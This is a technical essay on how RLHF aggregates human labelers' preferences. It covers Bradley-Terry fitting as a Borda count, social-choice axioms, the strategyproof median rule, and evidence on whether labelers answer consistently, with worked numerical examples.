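# Testing the theory of preference aggregation in language model alignment against real labelers

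## How human comparisons become one reward, and what the theorems promise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers people in ways they like. Developers ask people to compare the model's responses, fit a scoring function to their judgements, and train the model to score well on it. People disagree about which responses are better, so fitting the function combines differing opinions into one score. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways of combining preferences, includes many results about what such a combination can and cannot guarantee. Since about 2023, researchers have been applying those results to language models.

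Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of that work, describe the standard pipeline. The model produces candidate responses to a prompt, and a labeler, meaning a person who compares responses, picks the better of two. The picks of all labelers go into one dataset, usually with no record of who made which. The developers then fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a single number. Finally they tune the policy, the rule that maps a prompt to a distribution over responses, so that it maximises

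average r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(new policy, starting policy).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution of responses is from the old one. A larger β lets the new distribution move further from the old one. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, tune the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they pool the labelers' comparisons in the same way.

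### From picks to a number

The link between picks and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that a person whose reward function is r prefers response a to response b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal rewards make the choice a coin flip, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit r, developers look for the rewards that make the observed picks as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising

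L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))),

where the sum runs over every comparison in the pooled dataset. No term in L refers to the labeler. The formula describes one person whose answers waver, and the loss applies it to a crowd as though the crowd were that person. A quarrel between two firm opinions therefore enters the fit exactly as one person's indecision does.

In a small example, three labelers each compare all pairs of the responses a, b and c without error. Labelers 1 and 2 rank a above b above c, while labeler 3 ranks b above c above a. Of the nine comparisons, a wins four, b wins four and c wins one. With c's reward set at 0 (only differences matter), minimizing L gives a and b the same reward, ln 5, or about 1.61. The fitted model predicts that a beats b half the time, although two of the three labelers prefer a, and that b beats c five times in six, although all three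 prefer b. No single reward function could match all these shares, but the fit does match each response's total number of wins.

Tuning then optimises the model against those numbers. If the starting model produces each response a third of the time and β is 1, the best policy gives a and b a probability of 5/11 each and c 1/11. At β = 2, c's probability drops to 1/51. Halpern and colleagues point out that small aggregation errors can grow in this way when tuning optimises the policy hard against the reward.

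### Why the fit is a vote

The procedure is a voting rule because it matches total wins. The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century, scores each option by the share of pairwise contests it wins, averaged over voters and rivals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks responses exactly by their Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

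The proof uses the fact that the derivative of L with respect to r(y) is zero at the minimum. This means that the average over rivals z of 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) equals the average over z of the share of labelers who prefer y to z, which is y's Borda count. The first average rises whenever r(y) rises, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward, and vice versa.

This result depends on four conditions. There must be enough comparisons to reveal the true preference shares. The pairs must be drawn at random from one fixed distribution over responses (uniform in Siththaranjan and colleagues' version). The model must be able to give each response any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others. And L must have a finite minimum, which Siththaranjan and colleagues ensure by adding a small penalty on large rewards. Real reward models violate at least the third condition,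 because one neural network scores every response, and a change that raises one response's score also shifts others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulation where a hidden factor either doubled the value of certain options or reduced it to zero. The learned scores followed the Borda count, not average utility. They also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful output, the reward model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the one trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the one trained on both. The intermediate rate for the combined data fits the Borda account, but almost any kind of averaging would have produced an intermediate rate.

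Borda counts favour responses that do fairly well against every alternative, so they can rank one response first even when a majority prefers another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three to two, but red has seven wins in total and blue has six, so the fitted reward ranks red first.

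The result also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose the three labelers above also see c′, a paraphrase of c that all of them find slightly worse. Now a has six wins and b has seven, so b takes the lead although no labeler has changed their mind. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this situation is not unusual. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, proved that the standard fit is not robust to such near-copies, and that giving less weight to responses with many similar ones in the dataset makes it robust, relative to a chosen measure of similarity.

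Data cleaning can change the voting rule. When several labelers judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the three-labeler case, a wins two such contests, b wins one and c wins none, so a comes first, whereas the pooled fit had a tie. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does agree with pairwise majorities if a single labeler judges each comparison.

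Outsiders can seldom tell from published reports which rule a developer applied, or why. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) examined landmark papers and found that the reasons given for such choices were often partial, implicit or absent. OpenAI's 2022 report on InstructGPT is unusually frank about whose preferences count. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject labelers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's team let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. DeepMind's team asked labelers whether a response broke specific rules. The three developers thus asked different groups of people different questions, and a theorem about averaging the public's preferences hardly applies to a panel hired for agreeing with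 the staff.

### The properties that the theorems concern

Social welfare is the labelers' average expected reward under a policy π: W(π) = (1/k) Σ J_i(π), where k is the number of labelers and J_i(π) is labeler i's expected reward. Suppose labelers 1 and 2 value answer a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, while labeler 3 values b at 1, c at 0.2 and a at 0. Always answering with b then yields a welfare of 0.93, against 0.67 for a. If the first two labelers valued b at 0.1 instead, b's welfare would fall to 0.40, below a's, but each labeler would still pick the same answer in every comparison.

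Comparisons of this kind don't show how strongly someone prefers one response to another, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method that uses only these comparisons can always recover the ordering of responses by average reward. In their example, most users of a college-admissions assistant come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the fit gives that content a lower reward, which greatly harms the few who need it. They also proved that the Bradley-Terry fit does order responses by average reward if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with mild conditions on the distribution's shape. Whether real disagreement meets these conditions is an empirical question, and in the grant example it plainly does not.

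A method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a policy they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines misreporting as answering every comparison as a person with some other reward function would, so flipping individual answers afterwards does not count. Gains are measured in expected reward, and ε-strategyproofness allows a gain of at most ε. The standard fit is not strategyproof. If labeler 1, who likes a best and c least, pretends to prefer c to b, the wins become four for a, three for b and two for c, which breaks the tie between a and b in favour of a.

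Two of the axioms come from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024). Pareto optimality requires that if every labeler prefers one response to another, the learned reward ranks them that way. Here, all three labelers prefer b to c, so b must score higher. Some writers call this unanimity, but *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for a weaker requirement, that a method do what everyone wants when all labelers have identical preferences on everything.

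Pairwise majority consistency requires the learned reward to reproduce the majority ranking whenever the majority preferences over all pairs form a ranking. In the running example they form the ranking a over b over c, but the pooled fit fails to reproduce it because it gives a and b equal reward. For restricted reward models, Ge and colleagues apply the requirement only if some reward function in the permitted class could produce that ranking.

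Majority preferences may not form a ranking, even when each labeler is consistent. If one labeler ranks three responses a, b, c from best to worst, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b, then two out of three prefer a to b, two out of three prefer b to c, and two out of three prefer c to a. This is called a Condorcet cycle. In this case, pairwise majority consistency does not constrain the rewards, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward.

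### Three families of guarantee and what they assume

Some theorems concern whether labelers can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that preventing this entirely can make the resulting policy much worse, and they propose an approximately strategyproof rule based on the median of the labelers' estimated reward weights. Other theorems test aggregation rules against axioms. Ge and colleagues consider two, one about agreement among labelers and one about majorities. They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both when rewards must be linear, and they construct another rule that satisfies both. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines what is lost by imposing such axioms. A third group of theorems bounds the loss in average welfare from seeing only comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by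 distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare a method achieves.

A linear reward has the form r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response, and θ is how much weight a person gives each feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this assumption standard in theoretical work on RLHF. The assumption corresponds to freezing a pretrained network and training only a final layer. Halpern and colleagues treat it as a special case that is convenient for analysis, because many developers train the features as well.

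| Assumption | Incentives | Axioms | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and stable answers | Stable preferences; truthfulness is the aim | Both | Both |
| Bradley-Terry noise | Yes | No: labelers give exact rankings | Yes |
| Linear rewards in known features | Yes | Yes | Not for the main bounds |
| Coverage: comparisons span what matters | Yes, labeler by labeler | Every labeler ranks every response | For RLHF, independently drawn pairs |
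| Labelers represent the population | For welfare claims | For claims about the wider public | For claims about the wider public |

Coverage is how well the compared responses span the feature directions that the evaluated policies depend on. Kleine Buening and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that labelers are representative. This assumption is easy to overlook in the work on axioms, because a rule can respect every unanimous preference of forty contractors and still offend most users.

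### What it can mean to test a theorem

Data can test a theorem's assumptions, though it cannot refute the proof. For example, researchers can show a labeler the same pair twice, some weeks apart, and count how often the choice changes. If an assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A method may resist manipulation well even if labelers' rewards are not linear, though the theorem then gives no reason to expect this.

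A bound can also be true but too loose to be useful. Many of these results limit an error to some multiple of √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. With 4,096 features and 100 comparisons, √(d/n) is 6.4, before any constants. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no labeler could gain more than 1 by lying, so a bound of 6.4 on that gain adds no information. The test here is to put real values of d, n and the constants into the formula and check whether the resulting bound is small enough to be useful.

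Ge and colleagues show that for some responses, features and labelers, the fit reverses a unanimous preference. Negative theorems like this one don't establish how often the failure happens, so that has to be measured. An and Du (2026) argue more generally in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that classical guarantees are typically worst-case and ignore how real data are distributed. In their view, this makes the theory too pessimistic about methods that do well on realistic data, and too optimistic where the data shift or people adapt their behaviour.

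The field has produced far more proofs than empirical tests. All five theorems in Halpern and colleagues' survey concern a single prompt, and most take the population's preference shares as known. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the need for a reward model to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who never labeled anything, and that a reward model that satisfies an axiom need not produce a policy that does. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) had already described differences between elections and RLHF that affect how the classical results carry over. Wojtowicz and colleagues do use human data, comparing the welfare effects of several aggregation rules on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. Most of the tests above need a record of who made each comparison, which anonymous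 pooling discards, and ideally several labelers on the same pair.

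## Strategyproof aggregation: the impossibility result and the median rule

In the pooled fit, labeler 1 could break the tie between a and b by misreporting one preference. Developers who record who made each comparison can instead estimate a separate reward for each labeler and then combine the estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that do this and find that labelers can manipulate them too.

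In their model, labeler i has a linear reward with a weight vector θ_i of length at most B. The developers fix n pairs of responses for each labeler in advance, so a dishonest labeler can manipulate only the answers. Labelers want a policy that scores well on their own true reward, and the model does not include payments. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan instead model labelers who choose how much effort to make as well as whether to be truthful. Research on corrupted data assumes that an adversary has altered some fraction of the labels.

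### How one labeler can move the outcome

The simplest case has two labelers and two responses. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). Response a gives each labeler a reward of 0.5. Response b gives labeler 1 a reward of 0.75 and labeler 2 nothing, an average of 0.375. A method that maximises average welfare therefore picks response a.

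Now suppose labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature and answers as if their weights were (1, −1). Labeler 1's reported value is then 0 for a and still 0.75 for b. The average reported values are 0.25 for a and 0.375 for b, so the method switches to b. Labeler 1 gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses 0.5.

This lie would be hard to spot. By the Bradley-Terry formula, labeler 1 would pick b over a in 56% of repeated comparisons when honest and 68% when lying. Labeler 1 keeps the two responses in the same order and only overstates the difference between them. Any method that adds up strengths of preference gives people a reason to exaggerate in this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the example against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a 2024 method from Zhong and colleagues that maximises a cautious estimate of average reward. They assume enough data for exact estimates, so the weakness does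 not come from noise.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in the same year, picks the policy under which the worst-off labeler does best. Under this rule, a labeler can gain by appearing worse off than they are. Suppose labeler 1 and the two responses stay the same, but labeler 2 now has the weights (1/2, 1/2). Response a is then worth 0.5 to both labelers, while b is worth 0.75 to labeler 1 and 0.375 to labeler 2, so the method picks a. If labeler 1 again reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth 0 to labeler 1. The worst-off labeler under b gets 0.375, so the method picks b and labeler 1 again gains 0.25. If the policy can mix the two responses instead of always giving the same one, the method chooses b with probability 4/7, and labeler 1's gain shrinks to 0.14.

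The harm to other labelers can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case with three features, the last of which matters to nobody. Suppose there are five labelers and B is 1. Four labelers have weights (0.25, 0, 0) and the fifth has (0, 1, 0). Response a has features (0.990, 0, 0) and b has (0, 0.1, 0.995). If everyone answers honestly, the method picks a, and average welfare is 0.198. The fifth labeler gets nothing from a, and so claims weights of (0, 0, 1). The total reported welfare is then 0.995 for b and 0.990 for a, so the method picks b. True average welfare drops to 0.02. Replacing the 0.1 with a smaller number, and adjusting the other features to match, can bring this average arbitrarily close to zero.

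The example needs a lopsided group, in which the liar claims all the weight that the cap allows and the other four together have no more than that. If each of the four had a weight of 0.5, the same lie would fail. The loss in the proof is nearly BL (where L is the greatest length of a feature vector) because welfare there is the sum of the labelers' rewards. If welfare is defined as the average, the loss is BL/k, which is still almost everything the labelers could have had. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length would stop this lie from working, but it would ignore real differences in how much people care. It would not stop the lie in the two-labeler case, where b would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

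### The price of complete protection

A developer could insist on a method under which labelers never gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, which is 2.5% for 40 labelers. More data do not raise this limit, because it holds even if the algorithm has the exact value of every reported weight.

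The proof turns a strategyproof RLHF method into a voting rule and then applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. By this theorem, if a deterministic voting rule can elect at least three options and no voter can ever gain by lying, the rule is a dictatorship, which always elects the favourite of one fixed voter.

The conversion uses one prompt and m responses, each with its own feature, so the first response has features (1, 0, 0, ...), the second (0, 1, 0, ...), and so on. A labeler's weights can then encode any ranking. The labeler's favourite gets a weight of 1, the second choice gets 1 − δ for some tiny δ, and the rest get weights close to 0, in order of preference. The voting rule converts the ballots into such weights, runs the RLHF method on them and elects the resulting response. If no labeler can gain by misreporting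 their preferences under the RLHF method, no voter can do so under the voting rule.

If the rule can elect only two of the responses and four or more are available, all the labelers may rank two others on top, and the outcome is then worth almost nothing to anyone. A rule that avoids this must be able to elect three or more, and is therefore a dictatorship. But the dictator's favourite may be a response that everyone else ranks last, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. Electing the dictator's favourite then gives an average welfare of about 1/k, compared with about 1 for the second choice. The dictatorship still elects the dictator's favourite, even though the dictator would lose only δ under the second choice.

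Language models choose responses at random, so a theorem about deterministic rules is not enough. For randomised policies, the appendix relies on a later result by Gibbard (1978). As Kleine Buening and colleagues state it, a strategyproof rule with random outcomes must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that can only choose between two fixed options. They then consider labelers who each have a different favourite but share a second choice that is almost as good. A dictatorship never picks the shared choice, and the two-option rules rarely pick it if enough responses could have been the shared one. Welfare therefore stays near 1/k of the best possible.

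That wording of the 1978 result is slightly too strong. A rule that tosses a coin between labeler 1's two favourite responses and ignores everyone else is strategyproof, because labeler 1 does best by naming the true favourites and nobody else has any influence. But it is not a lottery over dictatorships and fixed pairs. In the case just described, it picks the shared choice half the time and achieves about half of the best possible welfare. The bound still seems to hold in a modified case where each labeler has 99 private favourites, all worth nearly 1, ahead of the shared response. A strategyproof rule that follows one labeler's ranking and otherwise treats all responses alike can give the hundredth choice at most a 1% chance, because otherwise the labeler could gain by reporting a different order.

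The bound can't be made much harsher for non-negative rewards. Drawing one labeler at random and following that person's wishes is strategyproof, and it always achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare because each labeler has a 1/k chance of getting their own favourite policy. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how closely real labelers resemble those in the proof, whose favourites are worthless to everyone else, and the theorem doesn't establish how close that resemblance is.

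### The median rule, step by step

The lower bound applies to methods that must handle every possible set of responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by restricting the responses and tolerating small gains from lying. Their five-step algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), builds on a result from voting theory: if each voter has an ideal point on a line and likes outcomes less the further they are from that point, choosing the median ideal point is strategyproof.

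1. For each labeler i, find the weights θ̂_i that make that labeler's n answers most likely under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Surround θ̂_i with a confidence set C_i. It contains every θ for which √((θ − θ̂_i)ᵀ Σ_i (θ − θ̂_i)) is at most about √((d + log(k/δ))/n). Here d is the number of features, δ is now the accepted chance of error, and Σ_i is the average of xxᵀ over the labeler's pairs, with x the difference between the two responses' features. The set is narrow in directions where the compared responses differed a lot, and wide elsewhere.
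3. Take one θ_i from each C_i and compute the median of the k values separately for each feature. Repeating this for every possible selection gives a set of candidate medians.
4. Score each policy π by the lowest value of ⟨θ, z_π⟩ among the candidate medians θ, where z_π is the average feature vector of the responses that π produces.
5. Output the policy with the highest score.

The restriction on responses requires the achievable vectors z_π to fill a hyperrectangle, a box in d dimensions. If each of two features can range from −1 to 1, every pair of values in that range must be achievable by some policy.

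With unlimited data, the confidence sets shrink to points, so only one candidate median remains. Within a box, the best policy for that median sets each feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. With an odd number of labelers, the median weight is positive exactly when most of them give the feature a positive weight. The algorithm therefore amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature between "more" and "less".

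A labeler cannot gain by lying in such a vote. Suppose five labelers give a feature the weights −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The median is −0.1, so the policy minimises the feature. If the labeler at 0.2 claimed a weight of 100, the median would still be −0.1, whereas the average would jump from −0.02 to nearly 20. Claiming a negative weight could only add to the majority that wants the feature minimised. Since the features in a box move independently, no labeler has to concede one feature to win on another.

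### What a labeler can still gain

With limited data, the protection is only approximate, and the possible gain from misreporting is about as large as the uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose there is one labeler and one feature, which the policy can set anywhere between −1 and 1. The labeler's true weight is 0.1, and the confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3. Any setting other than 0 might do harm, so the pessimistic rule chooses 0 and the labeler gets nothing. If the labeler instead answers as if the weight were 0.5, the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the rule sets the feature to 1, and the labeler gains 0.1. If the true weight were above 0.2, honest answers would give an interval of the same width entirely above zero, and exaggerating would gain nothing.

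Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a general bound of this form. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i can gain at most

C · κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where C is a constant and κ_i is the largest value of √(z_πᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ z_π) over all policies π. The coefficient κ_i is large if some policy depends on a direction that the labeler's comparisons hardly explored. Only the choice of pairs affects it, so the labeler cannot change it by answering differently. How large it is for real comparisons is an empirical matter.

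Guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset normally require the data to cover only the best policy, but the incentive bound requires coverage of every policy because misleading answers could make the algorithm choose almost any of them. If the other labelers are honest, Kleine Buening and colleagues require coverage only of the policy that results when everyone tells the truth, and honesty is then an approximate equilibrium.

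The constant C can also be large. The proof includes a factor of 2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB), where LB is the largest reward that a response can have. This factor is about 5 when LB is 1 and about 150 when LB is 5. A labeler with very strong preferences gives the same answer nearly every time, which reveals little about how strong those preferences are. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the results to multi-step decisions, such as conversations, where the exponent grows with the number of steps. With ten steps and LB equal to 1, the factor is about 22,000.

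Exaggeration does not necessarily harm the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under their algorithm, a labeler who follows a weakly dominant strategy (one at least as good as any other, whatever the other labelers do) keeps the sign of every true weight and at most inflates its size. Their welfare guarantee for honest labelers also holds for labelers who exaggerate in this way.

The algorithm leaves out the penalty that ordinary RLHF applies to policies that move far from the starting model. With that penalty, the policy responds to the size of the median as well as its sign, so a labeler can gain by exaggerating even with unlimited data, unless labelers themselves value staying close to the starting model. Suppose three labelers give a feature the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the starting model produces the feature in half of its responses. With the penalty coefficient β set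 to 1 and honest reports, the median is 0.5 and the tuned policy produces the feature 62% of the time. If the middle labeler reports a weight of 2 instead, the median rises to 1 and the share to 73%, which increases that labeler's expected utility by about 0.05.

### When the responses do not fill a box

The proof of the lower bound gives every response its own feature, so more of one feature always means less of the others. In a box, one feature can increase without reducing the others. Real responses probably fall between these two cases, where the median rule can fail even if the algorithm knows every labeler's weights exactly. The following example is a new calculation, not one from Kleine Buening and colleagues.

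Three labelers have weights (1, 0.4), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). The only responses are a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and b, with features (3/4, 0), both from the first manipulation.

| Labeler 1 reports | Median weights | Score of a | Score of b | Choice | Labeler 1's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4), the truth | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.375 | a | 0.70 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.375 | b | 0.75 |

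Labeler 1 likes both features but prefers the first. When only a and b are available, getting more of the first feature means getting less of the second, so labeler 1 gains by hiding a small but real liking for the second. This lowers average welfare from 0.48 to 0.375. Letting the policy mix a and b would not help, because the score of a mixture lies between the scores of its parts. If the available feature vectors formed a box, there would also be a response with features (3/4, 1/2). The median rule would choose it, and labeler 1 would get 0.95 by answering honestly.

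The assumption is a strong one for a language model. A box in which 20 features vary has about a million corners, and each corner must be reached by some policy. If there are finitely many prompts, the condition must hold for each prompt separately, because an average of convex regions is a box only if every region is a box, possibly flat in some directions. For example, if thoroughness and brevity are two of the features, then for any prompt where responses can vary in both, some response must be at once as thorough and as brief as any other.

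The rule's result also depends on the axes used to describe the features. Three labelers with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) have a median of (0, 0), so the rule ranks all policies equally. If a developer described the same preferences using the sum and difference of the two features, the median would correspond to weights of (0.5, 0.5) on the original features, and the rule would rank policies with more of both higher. The features in the final layer of a trained network come from optimisation, and nothing in that process singles out one set of axes as the right one for a vote.

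Researchers could test how far the feature values of real responses are from forming a box. For a set of prompts, they could sample many responses, record the highest value any policy can reach on each feature, and check how close a single policy comes to reaching all of them at once. They would then repeat the check for other combinations of high and low values.

### From the median to the mean

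Preventing lies would be of little use if the resulting policy served people badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with honest labelers and with probability at least 1 − δ, average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

C₁ · √(d · log(k/δ)/k) + C₂ · k · √((d + log(k/δ))/n) · κ*,

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy, for the labeler whose comparisons cover it worst. The first term bounds the loss from using the median in place of the mean, and the second bounds the loss from estimating weights with limited data.

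The second term grows with the number of labelers. Ignoring the logarithms and setting the constants and κ* to 1, with ten features it would take 1,000 labelers to bring the first term down to 0.1, and then a billion comparisons from each of them to do the same for the second. The factor k probably reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of the rule. The proof replaces the labelers' true weights with estimates one labeler at a time and adds up k separate errors, but for any single feature, the median cannot move by more than the largest of those errors. The factor k also remains in the bound when all labelers have identical rewards, and it is hard to see why adding labelers who agree should make the result worse. For comparison, Kleine Buening and colleagues note that no RLHF algorithm in their setting can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(d/n).

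The first term has a more serious problem. It implies that the median approaches the mean as the number of labelers grows, which is not true in general. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 0 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The mean is 0.4 and the median is 0, and recruiting a million labelers from the same population would not change either figure.

The claim that the gap closes rests on a lemma in the appendix, which assumes that labelers' weights are independent draws from one sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning that the chance of a weight lying further than u from the mean falls at least as fast as exp(−cu²/σ²) for some constants c and σ. Every bounded distribution is sub-Gaussian, and the cap B bounds the weights, so the 60/40 population meets this condition. The proof uses the fact that the median can exceed the mean by t only if at least half the weights do, and then assumes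 that the expected share of such weights is well below one half. Sub-Gaussian tails ensure this for large t but not for small t. In the 60/40 population, six labelers in ten have weights 0.4 below the mean, so the corresponding argument for medians below the mean fails.

The lemma would hold under a stronger assumption, such as that the weights on each feature are symmetrically distributed with many labelers near the centre. Without such an assumption, the welfare bound needs an extra term for the distance between the population's median and mean, and adding labelers or comparisons does not shrink that term. For any one feature, the distance is at most one standard deviation of the weights, which is a loose limit when labelers disagree strongly.

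Inside a box, the median and the mean need not be equal, because only the sign of the median affects the policy once data are plentiful. Problems arise when their signs differ. If the 60% in the example instead have a weight of −0.01, and the feature can range from −1 to 1, the median is −0.01 and the rule sets the feature to −1. The mean is 0.394, so the feature contributes −0.394 to average welfare, when setting it to 1 would have contributed 0.394. This happens because the rule follows the majority's faint dislike despite the minority's strong preference. The families who needed information about grants in the example by Siththaranjan and colleagues would be in the same position under this rule as under the pooled fit.

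The median rule resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel. For the same reason, it loses welfare when a majority's weak preferences oppose a minority's strong ones. The box assumption removes the conflicts between features that let people gain by lying, but it does not address this loss. Only an assumption about the population can, and Kleine Buening and colleagues have not tested one on human data. The March 2025 version of their paper contains proofs but no experiments, and the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, mentions no experiments.

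Researchers could measure the welfare loss from the median rule without any dishonest labelers. They would estimate each labeler's weights and compare the signs of the median and mean weights for each feature. Where the signs differ, the average welfare loss on that feature is the absolute value of the mean weight multiplied by the feature's range.

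## Whether labelers answer truthfully and from stable preferences

To prove their guarantees for the median rule, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that an honest labeler has one fixed reward function and draws each answer from the Bradley-Terry probabilities it implies. They also assume that a dishonest labeler answers in the same way but uses a different reward function. Researchers have tested the first assumption much more than the second.

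### What the model allows to vary

The model allows a labeler to give different answers to the same comparison. If a labeler's reward for one response is 1 higher than for the other, they pick it 73% of the time, so if they see the pair twice, their two answers will differ 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). If the reward is 3 higher, the answers will differ 9% of the time.

Under the model, a labeler's probability of picking one response over another stays fixed. If a labeler picks response a 73% of the time one week and 40% of the time the next, no single reward function describes the answers. The same is true if the probability depends on which response appears on the left. A test of stability therefore has to check whether the probability changes with time, wording or order, not just count changed answers.

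A labeler with no opinion also fits the model, since all their rewards are equal and they choose either answer with equal probability. Such labelers can still be a problem for the median rule. Suppose six labelers want more of some feature, three want less and ten have no view. The median of the 19 weights is 0, so the rule doesn't favour moving the feature either way, although labelers with a view favour more of it by two to one. If the six and the three feel equally strongly, the average weight would still be positive.

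### Ratings that change between similar prompts

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Both scales run to 100. The paper used a text-similarity model to find similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

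By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median labeler's rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The gap between 20% and 56% in PRISM suggests that a few people with many similar pairs were much more consistent than the typical labeler, unless the median leaves out people who had no inconsistencies. The reported average difference over all PRISM pairs, 23.7 points, is harder to explain. If four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by at least 58 on average, but the inconsistent pairs with identical text differ by an average of only 35.

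In each of these 44 identical cases, one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least twice. One participant gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no opinion to report. They judged 14 to be preferences formed on the spot, four to be misreadings of the task and one to be a real but unsettled view. They selected all 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so this breakdown doesn't show how often people score the same thing differently.

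A labeler can score the same response differently without having changed preferences. PRISM participants began each conversation by scoring several models' responses side by side, and a bland greeting may look worse next to a warm one. Pairwise comparison avoids part of this problem because the labeler always judges a response against a known alternative.

The PluriHarms data allow a more direct test of wording, though with only seven pairs of prompts. In three of the pairs, the prompts made equivalent requests in different words, and a labeler's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person rated a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls 100 and a similar request in other technical terms 0. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful than the other. Labelers rated the supposedly less harmful prompt more than 15 points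 higher in 7.9% of 392 cases. The result on equivalent requests is harder to reconcile with a fixed reward than any other result on PRISM or PluriHarms, but it depends on three pairs of prompts and on the researchers' judgement that the requests in each pair were equivalent.

Less consistent labelers also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms labelers at the median level of inconsistency, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift caused by filtering, but the main text gives it as the difference between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by only 6.6 points.

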